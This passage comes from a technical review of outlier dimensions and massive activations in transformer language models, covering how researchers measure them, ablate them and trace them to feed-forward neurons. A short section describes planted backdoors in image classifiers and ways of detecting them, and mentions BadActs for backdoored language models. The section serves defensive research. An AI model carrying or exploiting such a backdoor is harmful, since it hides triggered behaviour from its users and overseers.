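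In XLNet's last layer, dimension 667 averages 180, while the other dimensions average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If dimension 667 were 180 at every token, two random tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The last layer's measured average similarity is at most 0.887, because layers 10 and 11 have the highest averages and the lower of those is 0.887. Dimension 667 must therefore vary considerably between tokens.

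That variation matters more than the high average. A dimension with the same large value everywhere raises all similarities, but the other dimensions still largely determine which pairs are most similar. A dimension that is both large and variable can determine the ranking of pairs by itself. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and recalculated the similarities. In XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one dimension removed, but 23% with three removed.

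Their preferred remedy is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its mean over a collection of texts and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between words then matched human ratings better in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also have very high variance.

Ordinary cosine similarity can also understate a match. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) compares vectors with directions that lie mainly in the high-variance dimensions, and warns that weighting all dimensions equally could have this effect.

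Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate similarity hardly changed the predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues, however, raised XLNet's prediction error from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two dimensions. The two papers may have picked different dimensions, but Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled theirs in every layer. In BERT-base, disabling the outliers in the last layer alone did little harm.

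### Counting layers and tokens

Dettmers and colleagues turned persistence into an explicit rule for activations in 2022. A dimension is an outlier if it meets three conditions:

- its values reach a magnitude of at least 6;
- this happens in at least 25% of the layers;
- it happens at at least 6% of the token positions.

In a model with 32 layers and a text of 2,048 tokens, that means at least 8 layers and 123 positions. Dettmers and colleagues look at the inputs to the attention projections and to the first half of the feed-forward block. Most language models normalize these inputs, which probably explains why a fixed cutoff worked. Ordinary dimensions in their models usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

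The cutoff of 6 came from experiments with 8-bit arithmetic, in which perplexity stopped getting worse once values of 6 or more were handled in higher precision. Dettmers and colleagues tuned the other two cutoffs to leave a single outlier in the smallest model, which they describe as having 125 million parameters. The next candidate dimension in that model was large in only one layer.

Their results fit this account best if the model was the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, because it has one outlier, at exactly 25% of layers and 6% of positions. The 125-million-parameter model has two. In either case, the single outlier in the smallest model is a product of the tuning and not a finding. The counts for the other models are more informative:

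| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
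| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

The Fairseq models come from Meta, and GPT-J comes from EleutherAI.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model produces the large values mentioned earlier, about 150,000 per 2,048-token text, in just six dimensions. If the model has 32 layers, as is usual at this size, those dimensions hold 393,216 values per text, so roughly 38% pass the cutoff. In the most common outlier dimension, the middle half of the values lies between −44 and −35. Nearly all outlier dimensions in the larger models keep the same sign throughout.

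### Removing the dimensions

Dettmers and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these dimensions by setting them to zero. Perplexity rose by 600–1000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed seven random dimensions instead. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also cut the average largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20%, while zeroing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3%.

Random dimensions are a weak control because their values are small. Replacing −40 with zero changes a token's vector far more than replacing 1 with zero. The test therefore shows that outlier dimensions matter much more than typical ones, but it can't separate the effect of their persistence from the effect of their size. The BERT experiment with the 24 largest biases comes closer, though it used a different kind of model.

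### Sudden by size, smooth by perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues found that the spread of outliers appears sudden when plotted against parameter count. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected jumps from 62% to 100% and the share of positions from 28% to 75%. The same spread follows a smooth exponential curve when plotted against perplexity, so they conclude that the outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and not just on its size.

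The best evidence for this is the number of outlier dimensions, which never falls as perplexity improves but does fall in one case as model size increases. The 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model has four outlier dimensions and a perplexity of 15.9, while the slightly larger GPT-2 has only two and a worse perplexity of 21.0.

The evidence for a sudden jump is weaker. It comes from two neighboring models from different organizations, so any difference between GPT-J and Meta's model could be the cause. The curve is also smooth partly because of the fitting. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 13.3, the share of layers affected goes from 64% to 52%, then 62%, then 100%. Ten models are too few to say whether the spread is sudden or gradual.

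### A threshold that did not transfer

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, applied the rule to models trained at the company Cohere. They examined several versions of a 6-billion-parameter model, each with different training settings, as well as fully trained models. They counted a dimension only if it qualified on 20 fixed text samples. With the cutoff at 6, they found no outlier dimensions in any of these models.

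They then repeated the tuning procedure to find the lowest cutoff that left one outlier in their smallest model (410 million parameters). This gave a cutoff of 4.2, but most versions still had no outliers. Finally, they tried a cutoff that adapts to each token, set at four standard deviations above that token's mean.

The table compares both rules with the relative loss of average accuracy after conversion to 8-bit numbers. The losses for the two fully trained models are calculated from the published averages.

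| Model | Outliers, cutoff 4.2 | Outliers, adaptive cutoff | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, weight decay 0.1, no gradient clipping | 0 | 2 | 0.09% |
| 6B, weight decay 0.001, no gradient clipping | 0 | 2 | 1.36% |
| 6B, float16, weight decay 0.01 | 6 | 8 | 1.73% |
| 410M, fully trained | 1 | 55 | about 0.9% |
| 6B, fully trained | 0 | 7 | about 0.7% |

The float16 version has the most outliers at a cutoff of 4.2 and also loses the most accuracy, but the count is a poor guide to accuracy loss in the other models. The first two versions have the same counts under both rules, yet one loses 15 times as much accuracy as the other. The 410-million-parameter model has 55 outliers under the adaptive rule and loses less than 1%. Ahmadian and colleagues found no clear link between these counts and quantization damage, and attribute the scarcity of outliers in their models to training choices.

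A fixed cutoff may not transfer between models because the values depend on the normalization step's learned gains. Two models could have equally persistent dimensions, but the one with smaller gains would have smaller values, perhaps all below 6. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the gains in the layer they examined varied about twice as much in the float16 version as in a comparable one trained with bfloat16. An adaptive cutoff avoids the problem of scale but reintroduces masking.

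A model can therefore have persistent dimensions even if its count under the 2022 rule is zero. Researchers could avoid relying on one borrowed threshold by reporting each dimension's typical magnitude relative to the others, along with the share of layers and tokens at which it is large.

### Why massive activations usually fail the rule

Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 rule to two Llama models, requiring a dimension to qualify in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these had massive activations, unlike dimension 1415 in LLaMA2-7B.

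This separation follows partly from the rule. In a text of 4,096 tokens, LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at no more than two tokens, or 0.05% of positions. The rule requires 6%, or 246 tokens, so dimension 1415 could qualify only if it were also above 6 at hundreds of ordinary tokens. But in a ten-token sentence, two tokens are 20% of the positions, and the same dimension could qualify through its massive activations alone. A persistence rule can therefore distinguish dimensions that stay large across many tokens from those with a few massive activations only in long texts.

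The ten outlier dimensions may also explain why the 100th largest magnitude in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state analyzed earlier was still 10.6. Ten dimensions that are large at each of about ten tokens would produce around 100 large values. Sun and colleagues do not list the positions of these values, so this is a guess.

Older methods often mix dimensions that are large across many tokens with those that are extreme at only a few. The dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel identified respond strongly to full stops, to the first token of the text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. A few extreme tokens may therefore account for the influence of some of these dimensions. More recently, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* confuses the two kinds by crediting Dettmers and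 colleagues with first identifying massive activations, although their rule selects for values that recur at many tokens.

A model can have both massive activations at particular tokens and dimensions that are large at most tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) calls these dimensions "residual sinks" and finds them by sorting dimensions by overall magnitude, which places the persistent ones at one edge of the plot. One of its models has massive activations at particular tokens, and its dimension 1423 is large at most tokens. Another has no prominent massive activations and a largest value of only 38.5, but its dimension 1572 is consistently larger than all the others.

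The same paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS has residual sinks but no massive activations. This conflicts with the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS-20B met the Sun criterion. Differences in model size, texts or definitions could explain the disagreement.

### Links to token frequency

In ordinary text, a few words such as "the" and "of" are very common and most words are rare. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that, in BERT and RoBERTa, the magnitude of outlier dimensions at a token correlates with how often that token occurs in the training data. The paper concludes that the skewed frequencies, not the transformer design as such, produce the outliers.

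The correlation with frequency doesn't explain all outlier dimensions. Some affect predictions most in the middle layers, where the correlation peaks, but others become more important toward the final layers, even though the correlation weakens there.

Work on newer models connects these dimensions to the frequency of the word the model predicts, instead of the word it reads. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models, using the rule described earlier that takes each dimension's median over 50,000 samples. They gave each model 100 words of text and compared its prediction with the actual next token.

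| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Removing the outlier dimensions also made the predictions more varied. Over the 50,000 samples, Pythia-12B normally predicted 7,504 different tokens, compared with 11,116 without its outlier dimensions. With only those dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

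The mechanism is simple because the last layer feeds directly into the prediction. The model scores each possible next token w by multiplying the last hidden vector h, entry by entry, with a learned vector $U_w$ for that token. Splitting the sum separates the outlier dimensions O from the rest:

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = \sum_{i \in O} h_i U_{w,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} h_i U_{w,i}$$

In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the" whether or not "the" fits the context. When the model correctly predicts another token, such as "States", the remaining 5,084 dimensions raise that token's score enough to win. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions work like a constant bonus for common words, which the other dimensions can override.

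This account fits five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores, even for the tokens they seem to favor. With only its outlier dimensions left, OPT-13B predicted "I" in 46,181 of the 50,000 samples. The third exception, Stable LM 2 12B, loses a lot of accuracy without its outlier dimensions, but they don't favor any particular token.

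The two frequency accounts also disagree about the effect of removing outlier dimensions. According to Macocco and colleagues, removing them made BERT predict more frequent words in the 2022 work but had the opposite effect in their own. They suggest that the type of model and the selection rule may explain the difference. Many of the last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so the two papers may be describing different mechanisms.

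### How much variance the top dimensions hold

Persistent dimensions can also distort summary measures of a whole model. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, compare eight models partly by how evenly their last-layer activations spread over different directions. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{K\,(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_K^2)}$$

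Here $s_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th of K perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 1/K if a single direction has all of it, so one dominant dimension could determine the result.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how much of the variance the top dimensions hold. Across models, the largest dimension held about 9% on average (range 1% to 17%), and the top five together held about 19% (range 4% to 31%). In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an even split would give each about 0.02%, so the variance is strongly concentrated, but most of it still lies outside the top five.

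They then capped the five highest-variance dimensions at three standard deviations on either side and recalculated the measures. The ranking of the eight models did not change for either the participation ratio or a related measure called effective rank.

This check is limited because capping mainly affects rare extremes. If a dimension is 1,000 at one token in 100 and zero elsewhere, the cap cuts its variance by about 90%. If a dimension instead varies widely at every token in a Gaussian pattern, the cap cuts its variance by only about 0.5%, however large that variance is. The stable ranking therefore shows that rare extremes in those five dimensions don't drive the comparison. Deleting or standardizing the dimensions would better test whether persistently large values do.

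Variance also misses outlier dimensions whose values are large but constant. Chakraborty and colleagues subtract the mean before they calculate the variance, so a dimension that equals −40 at every token has a variance of zero, even though it would easily pass the 2022 rule and could dominate cosine similarity.

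## What happens when flagged activations are changed

A scan can show which activations are extreme, but not whether the model's performance depends on them. To test this, researchers change an activation while the model runs and measure how much its performance drops. Zeroing whole outlier dimensions severely degrades performance, as described above, but it changes values at every token. Massive activations occur in only a few entries of the hidden state, so testing them requires a narrower change.

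### Zero, average and control

Sun and colleagues run the model up to the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrite those values in the layer's output, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The edit comes after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and after layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. One edit is enough in these models because a single layer writes the values and the running sum carries them to later layers.

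They compare three edits, each of which answers a different question:

| Edit | Question |
|---|---|
| Set the massive activations to zero | Does the trained model need these values? |
| Set them to their averages over 100 other texts | Does it need the way they vary from text to text? |
| Set equally many activations of about median size to zero | Does changing any few values do harm? |

The first two edits had opposite results:

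| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is the mean over five sets of questions. Three of the sets offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. LLaMA2 does no better than guessing without its massive activations, but zeroing activations of median size did no harm.

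The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B, they got a perplexity of 8,115 without a BOS token and 8,977 with one. For comparison, a model that gave all of LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

The zero edit shows only that a model that develops massive activations during training depends on them. As noted earlier, a transformer that never develops them can predict text about as well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports one model, trained with a different normalization setup, whose largest activation was only 92.

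### Why the average works as well as the original

Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, meaning constants that enter the calculation whatever the text says. They support this by splitting the output of an attention block into two parts:

$$\sum_{i} p_i v_i = \sum_{i \in C} p_i v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_i v_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the attention weight on token i, $v_i$ is that token's value vector, and C is the set of tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was nearly identical for all later tokens and very similar across different texts. The tokens in C therefore add roughly the same vector at every later token.

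Normalization partly explains this. Replacing the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B with its average typically changes it by hundreds of times the median magnitude, but its standard deviation is only 5.5% of its average. The same percentage holds for the second largest activation, as one would expect if the two values rise and fall together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports nearly fixed ratios between such values. If all the large entries of a token grow by 5%, its RMS also grows by about 5%, so the normalized vector hardly changes.

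The average edit is therefore a weak test of whether variation in overall scale matters, because normalization removes most of that variation before the next block. It is a better test of whether the ratios between the large values matter. These ratios could in principle carry information about the text, but LLaMA2 evidently doesn't rely on any such information.

The result also depends on which values go into the average. Su and colleagues replaced each extreme value at the first token with the average of its dimension over all tokens in the same prompt. Ordinary tokens dominate that average, so the edit removes most of the extreme value. Accuracy on four retrieval tasks, which require finding information in a text, fell from 28.9% to 21.9% in a smaller hybrid model and from 47.1% to 21.9% in a larger one. For the LLaMA2 result, Sun and colleagues averaged the massive activations themselves,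 so the two findings don't conflict.

### The size of the control

The median-sized control matches the number of edited values but not the size of the change. Zeroing an activation of 0.2 changes it by only 0.2, while zeroing the largest one changes it by more than 2,500. The control shows that changing just any four values doesn't break the model, but equally large changes to other activations still could.

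Su and colleagues looked for a better control in their two hybrid models. For each set of four extreme values, they searched the same token for four other values whose removal would change the vector by the same amount, to within 5%. They found no match in 4,096 attempts per model. Removing the four largest remaining values would typically produce only 7% of the required change in one model and 17% in the other.

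These values are far larger than everything around them, so a natural control of equal size may not exist. A researcher could instead add an artificial vector of the same length in other dimensions. This would test the network's sensitivity to large disturbances, although adding a large value is not quite the same as removing one.

### Register tokens in vision models

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on the large CLIP vision model by changing its two largest activations in layer 13. Zeroing them caused a significant drop in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, while replacing them with their averages made almost no difference.

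Sun and colleagues then ran a broader test on registers, the extra tokens that some vision models have. Darcet and colleagues had suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. To check this, Sun and colleagues replaced every register's entire vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers could no longer hold any information about the current image.

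| DINOv2 model with four registers | Original accuracy | Accuracy with averaged registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Three sizes of MAE, which have one such token, also kept the same accuracy. This is stronger evidence for a constant role than the language-model test, because the edit fixes whole vectors in all layers instead of a few entries in one layer. The result covers only classification, so tasks that need more detail, such as outlining objects, might still use image-specific information in the registers.

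### Seventeen more language models

Owen and colleagues applied the zero and average edits to 18 models, one of which, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. They computed separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, because the values at these positions differ greatly in scale. The table gives perplexity on WikiText with a BOS token:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
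|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
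| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Removing the flagged activations raised perplexity at least tenfold in nine models and by 11% or less in the other eight. Owen and colleagues call the activations in the first group "detrimental", meaning that removing them does harm. "Essential" is clearer, since the models work well with these activations in place.

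The Phi-2 result deserves little weight. Even with no activations changed, Phi-2's perplexity is twice that of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, probably because the test texts were 4,096 tokens long and Phi-2 was trained on texts of at most 2,048.

Replacing the flagged activations with their average changed WikiText perplexity by at most 0.02 in all 17 models when the input began with a BOS token. Without one, perplexity changed more in some models, such as Gemma-3-4B, where it rose from 8.47 to 9.00. In these cases, either the activations vary with the text in ways that affect the model's predictions, or a single average for all later tokens is too crude.

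Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates essential massive activations from harmless ones. Model family and size don't predict which are essential, because the activations are essential in Gemma-3-4B but not in the smaller or larger Gemma 3 model. Removal tends to do more damage in models whose largest activations rise suddenly, stay level and then fall suddenly across the layers, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps, and removal does little. This pattern is weak, and Gemma-7B is an exception, since its largest activations spike in the last layer but removing them causes the worst collapse of all.

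The experiment's design might produce part of this pattern. Owen and colleagues zero the values where they first appear. If one layer writes the whole value, as in LLaMA-2-7B, zeroing removes it permanently. If several layers contribute, the later ones can still add their shares, and the activation may become massive again. A small loss in such a model could mean that the activation matters little or that the edit didn't fully remove it. Plotting the per-layer maxima again after the edit would show which.

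A model can also get worse at specific tasks while its perplexity barely changes. Su and colleagues deleted only the largest value at the first token before each full-attention layer of a hybrid model with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity rose by 1%, from 9.49 to 9.59, but accuracy fell from 99.2% to 71.0% on one test that requires finding a detail hidden in a long text. Perplexity rose by more than 1% for Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, so their massive activations could matter for tasks that Owen and colleagues did not test.

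### Removing one value rescales all the others

Even a large loss of accuracy does not show that the deleted value stored something important, because the deletion also changes the rest of the token's vector. Before the next block receives the vector, normalization divides every entry by the vector's RMS. Deleting a large entry lowers the RMS, which makes all the other entries larger.

Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Leaving out the learned gains and ε, RMSNorm gives

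$$(100,\ 1) \to \frac{(100,\ 1)}{70.7} = (1.41,\ 0.014)$$

$$(0,\ 1) \to \frac{(0,\ 1)}{0.707} = (0,\ 1.41)$$

The experimenter changed only the first number, but the second is now 100 times larger when it reaches the next block. If the model then fails, the cause could be the loss of the 1.41 or the increase in the second number.

In general, if the deleted entries held a share p of the token's energy (its sum of squares), the remaining entries grow by a factor of

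$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}$$

This factor is close to 1 when other large entries remain. For example, deleting an entry that holds 10% of the energy increases the others by about 5%. The factor is large when the deleted entry holds nearly all the energy. It is about 156 in the earlier example with one activation of 2,000 and 4,095 of magnitude 0.2.

Trained models behave the same way. As noted earlier, zeroing the dominant dimension in a video model strengthened the next block's updates. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* reports that amplifying that dimension progressively weakened the updates.

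Su and colleagues separated the two possible causes by freezing the denominator. They set the four largest entries to zero but still divided the others by the original RMS. In the two-number example, this gives (0, 0.014), so the large entry is gone and the small one keeps its usual size. They tested two hybrid models on four retrieval tasks:

| | Smaller model (340M) | Larger model (1.3B) |
|---|---|---|
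| Unchanged | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four random entries set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |
| Four largest set to zero, ordinary RMS | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four largest set to zero, frozen RMS | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the smaller model, freezing the RMS recovered about 44% of the lost accuracy, so rescaling accounted for much of the apparent importance of these values. In the larger model, freezing the RMS made the accuracy loss worse, which suggests that rescaling partly compensated for the deletion. Both models still performed well below normal with the RMS frozen, so the extreme values matter apart from their effect on rescaling, but the size of the accuracy loss is a poor measure of how much they matter.

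The split also varies by task. On SWDE, one of the four tasks, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.3% with ordinary normalization but only to 29.7% with the frozen RMS. On FDA, it fell from 38.3% to 2.3% with ordinary normalization and to 7.0% with the frozen RMS. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per task. Differences of a few points on a single task could therefore be chance, but the contrast between SWDE and FDA with the frozen RMS is much larger.

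Deleting more values can also do less damage. In a third hybrid model, Su and colleagues deleted the largest values and measured average accuracy on ten tasks. Accuracy fell from 63.6% to 60.6% after one deletion, 44.7% after two and 49.6% after four. If each value simply stored separate information, deleting four should be at least as harmful as deleting two. After two deletions, the remaining large values may dominate the normalized vector and point it in an unfamiliar direction. Deleting those as well would then make the vector more like that of an ordinary token.

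Nobody has published the frozen-RMS control for LLaMA2 or the other standard models in the table above. These models collapse when the vector is edited, but without that control it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the missing value and how much from the rescaling.

### Making extreme values last longer

Su and colleagues also tried sustaining the first token's extreme values, which normally fall between full-attention layers. Without retraining the model, they kept the values there from dropping below the level of the previous peak. Average accuracy on the four retrieval tasks rose from 28.9% to 34.0% in the smaller model and from 47.1% to 50.6% in the larger one.

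Applying a closely related rule to random dimensions, or to a token that attracts little attention, left accuracy almost unchanged. This suggests that the location of the edit matters, although the values at those locations were also smaller. The method needs a normal run first to record the peaks. Accuracy on one retrieval task fell from 19.5% to 14.8% in the smaller model, and results on two tests of common sense and science barely changed.

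### Planted backdoors

Nobody knows in advance which units matter in an ordinary language model, but researchers can check flagged units in image classifiers with planted backdoors, where they know the harmful behavior and can measure whether removing a unit stops it. A backdoor makes a classifier give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small square pattern. In a simple version, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels.

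Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked for the responsible neurons in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They treat each filter that the network applies across the whole image as a neuron, and call it a backdoor neuron if removing it greatly reduces the classifier's error on images with the trigger. The trigger barely changed the distribution of an ordinary neuron's values before the nonlinear function, but it shifted a backdoor neuron's distribution far from the one without the trigger.

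Suppose a backdoor neuron has a mean of 0 on clean images and 10 on images with the trigger, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Its largest value over 500 clean images would be about 3, the same as for any other neuron on that scale. No statistic computed only from clean activations would flag it. But if 10% of the training images had the trigger, the neuron's mean over the whole training set would be 1 and its standard deviation about 3.2.

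ResNet-18 happens to keep a record of this. Its batch normalization layers store each neuron's mean and variance from training. One of the two detection methods therefore compares the stored mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ with the values μ and σ measured on clean images:

$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

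D is zero when the two match and about 0.75 for the neuron in the example. The method removes neurons whose D is more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. The other method, which needs the poisoned training data, standardizes each neuron's values and looks for unusually low entropy, a sign that the values do not follow a single bell curve.

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Before removal, the trigger worked 94% to 100% of the time. After removal, it worked at most 7.0% of the time with the first method and 8.9% with the second. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. On a harder set of images, one attack still succeeded 17% to 24% of the time.

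For comparison, ℓ∞ pruning, which selects neurons by their largest magnitude, stopped only one of the seven attacks, and the other six still worked at least 88% of the time. A change in distribution was therefore a good guide to the harmful neurons in this setting, unlike largest magnitude. The distribution methods work only if the trigger strongly shifts some individual neurons.

Later work found the same kind of shift. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that in a clean classifier, activations barely differ between images with and without the trigger. Its method corrects the shifted distribution instead of removing neurons, which could preserve any useful function those neurons have. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images and found that the selected neurons had much higher activations on the poisoned images, but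 only in backdoored models.

The comparison with stored training statistics does not carry over directly to most language models, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm do not store these statistics. *BadActs* (2024) instead measures the normal range of each neuron's output on clean text. It then measures how far the neurons depart from those ranges on a new text. If the total departure is high enough, it treats the text as poisoned and corrects the abnormal activations. This works without knowing the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only once someone uses it.

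## Which weights and layers produce the extreme values

A jump in the per-layer maximum shows which layer produces the extreme values, but a single layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 200 million weights. Researchers have narrowed the search by recording the largest values at every step inside the layer. In several models, they traced the extreme values to a handful of neurons, and sometimes to a single weight.

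### Following the values through one layer

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* lists the two largest magnitudes at each step of layer 2 in Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B, for a single text. These are the main steps:

| Step | Largest | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the layer | 15.93 | 10.58 |
| Output of the attention block | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Hidden state entering the feed-forward block | 16.03 | 10.01 |
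| The same, normalized | 4.19 | 3.87 |
| Gate values | 13.67 | 8.5 |
| Up values | 36.5 | 8.92 |
| Gate × up | 499.25 | 37.09 |
| Output of the feed-forward block | 328.25 | 303.25 |

No value in the attention block exceeds 16. The values jump in the feed-forward block, which computes a gate value and an up value for each neuron and multiplies them. The product of the largest gate value and the largest up value is 13.67 × 36.5 ≈ 499, so both must belong to the same neuron.

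That neuron produces nearly all of the extreme output. Removing its value before the final step lowered the largest output from 328 to 24. The final step multiplies each neuron's value by one weight per output dimension and adds up the results, so the neuron's weights must be about 0.55 to 0.7 in magnitude to turn its value of 499 into outputs of 328 and 303.

### Why the output can grow with the square of the input

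Most current language models use this gated design. For a normalized token vector h, the output of the feed-forward block is

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\bigl(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the d entries of h into one number per neuron. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication neuron by neuron, and $W_{\text{down}}$ converts the result back to d entries. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, changing 13.67 by less than 0.0001, but turns large negative numbers such as −13.67 into almost exactly zero.

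When the gate is open, the value of neuron j is therefore close to

$$z_j \approx (g_j\cdot h)(u_j\cdot h)$$

where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are that neuron's rows of the two matrices. Doubling h doubles both factors and quadruples the product.

Normalization prevents h from simply doubling, because it gives every token's vector the same length, √d, before the gains. The direction can still change. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that in LLaMA2-7B the output in each affected dimension k depends almost entirely on one direction. With the gains absorbed into the weights, this gives

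$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here s is a fixed trigger direction of length 1, θ is the angle between s and the token's vector, and $\lambda_k$ is a constant that depends on the weights. For a vector in a random direction, $d\cos^2\theta$ averages 1. In a model with d = 4,096 dimensions, it is 1,024 for a vector at 60 degrees to s, so that token's output is about a thousand times larger than the average for a random direction.

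The affected dimensions have nearly the same s, so they become extreme together and their values stay in nearly fixed ratios. The unusually large constants occur only in the blocks that write or cancel the massive activations.

Gating makes this growth easier but is not required for it. GPT-2 has no gate, and its massive activations first appear right after the nonlinear function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained a model with an ungated feed-forward block that peaked at 3,369, compared with 3,818 for the gated one. Replacing the block with a single linear layer or with more attention gave peaks of only 688 and 637, which built up over several layers.

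### Why the first token points that way

The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that this map moves whichever token comes first toward the trigger direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, 98.4% to 99.9% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first. Most exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training.

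Full stops and line breaks later in a text can become isolated much like the first token, because several attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) in the early layers make them attend mainly to themselves. Wang and colleagues also find that the first token and later tokens develop extreme values through different computations.

### One emergence layer

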